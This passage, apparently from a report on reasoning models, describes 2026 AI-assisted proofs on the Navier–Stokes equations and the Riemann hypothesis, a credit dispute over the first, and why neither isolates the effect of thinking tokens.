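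Systems built on reasoning models have since solved far more famous problems. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to infinite speed. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which adds up to about a century of agent time if all of them ran throughout. The article also describes a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

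In November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which only a computer could check in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

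These two proofs show that systems built on reasoning models can produce rigorous mathematics at the highest level. They are much weaker evidence about thinking tokens, because neither separates the effect of thinking from the effect of other help. Thousands of agents worked on the Navier–Stokes proof, and a human guided the Riemann proof. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".
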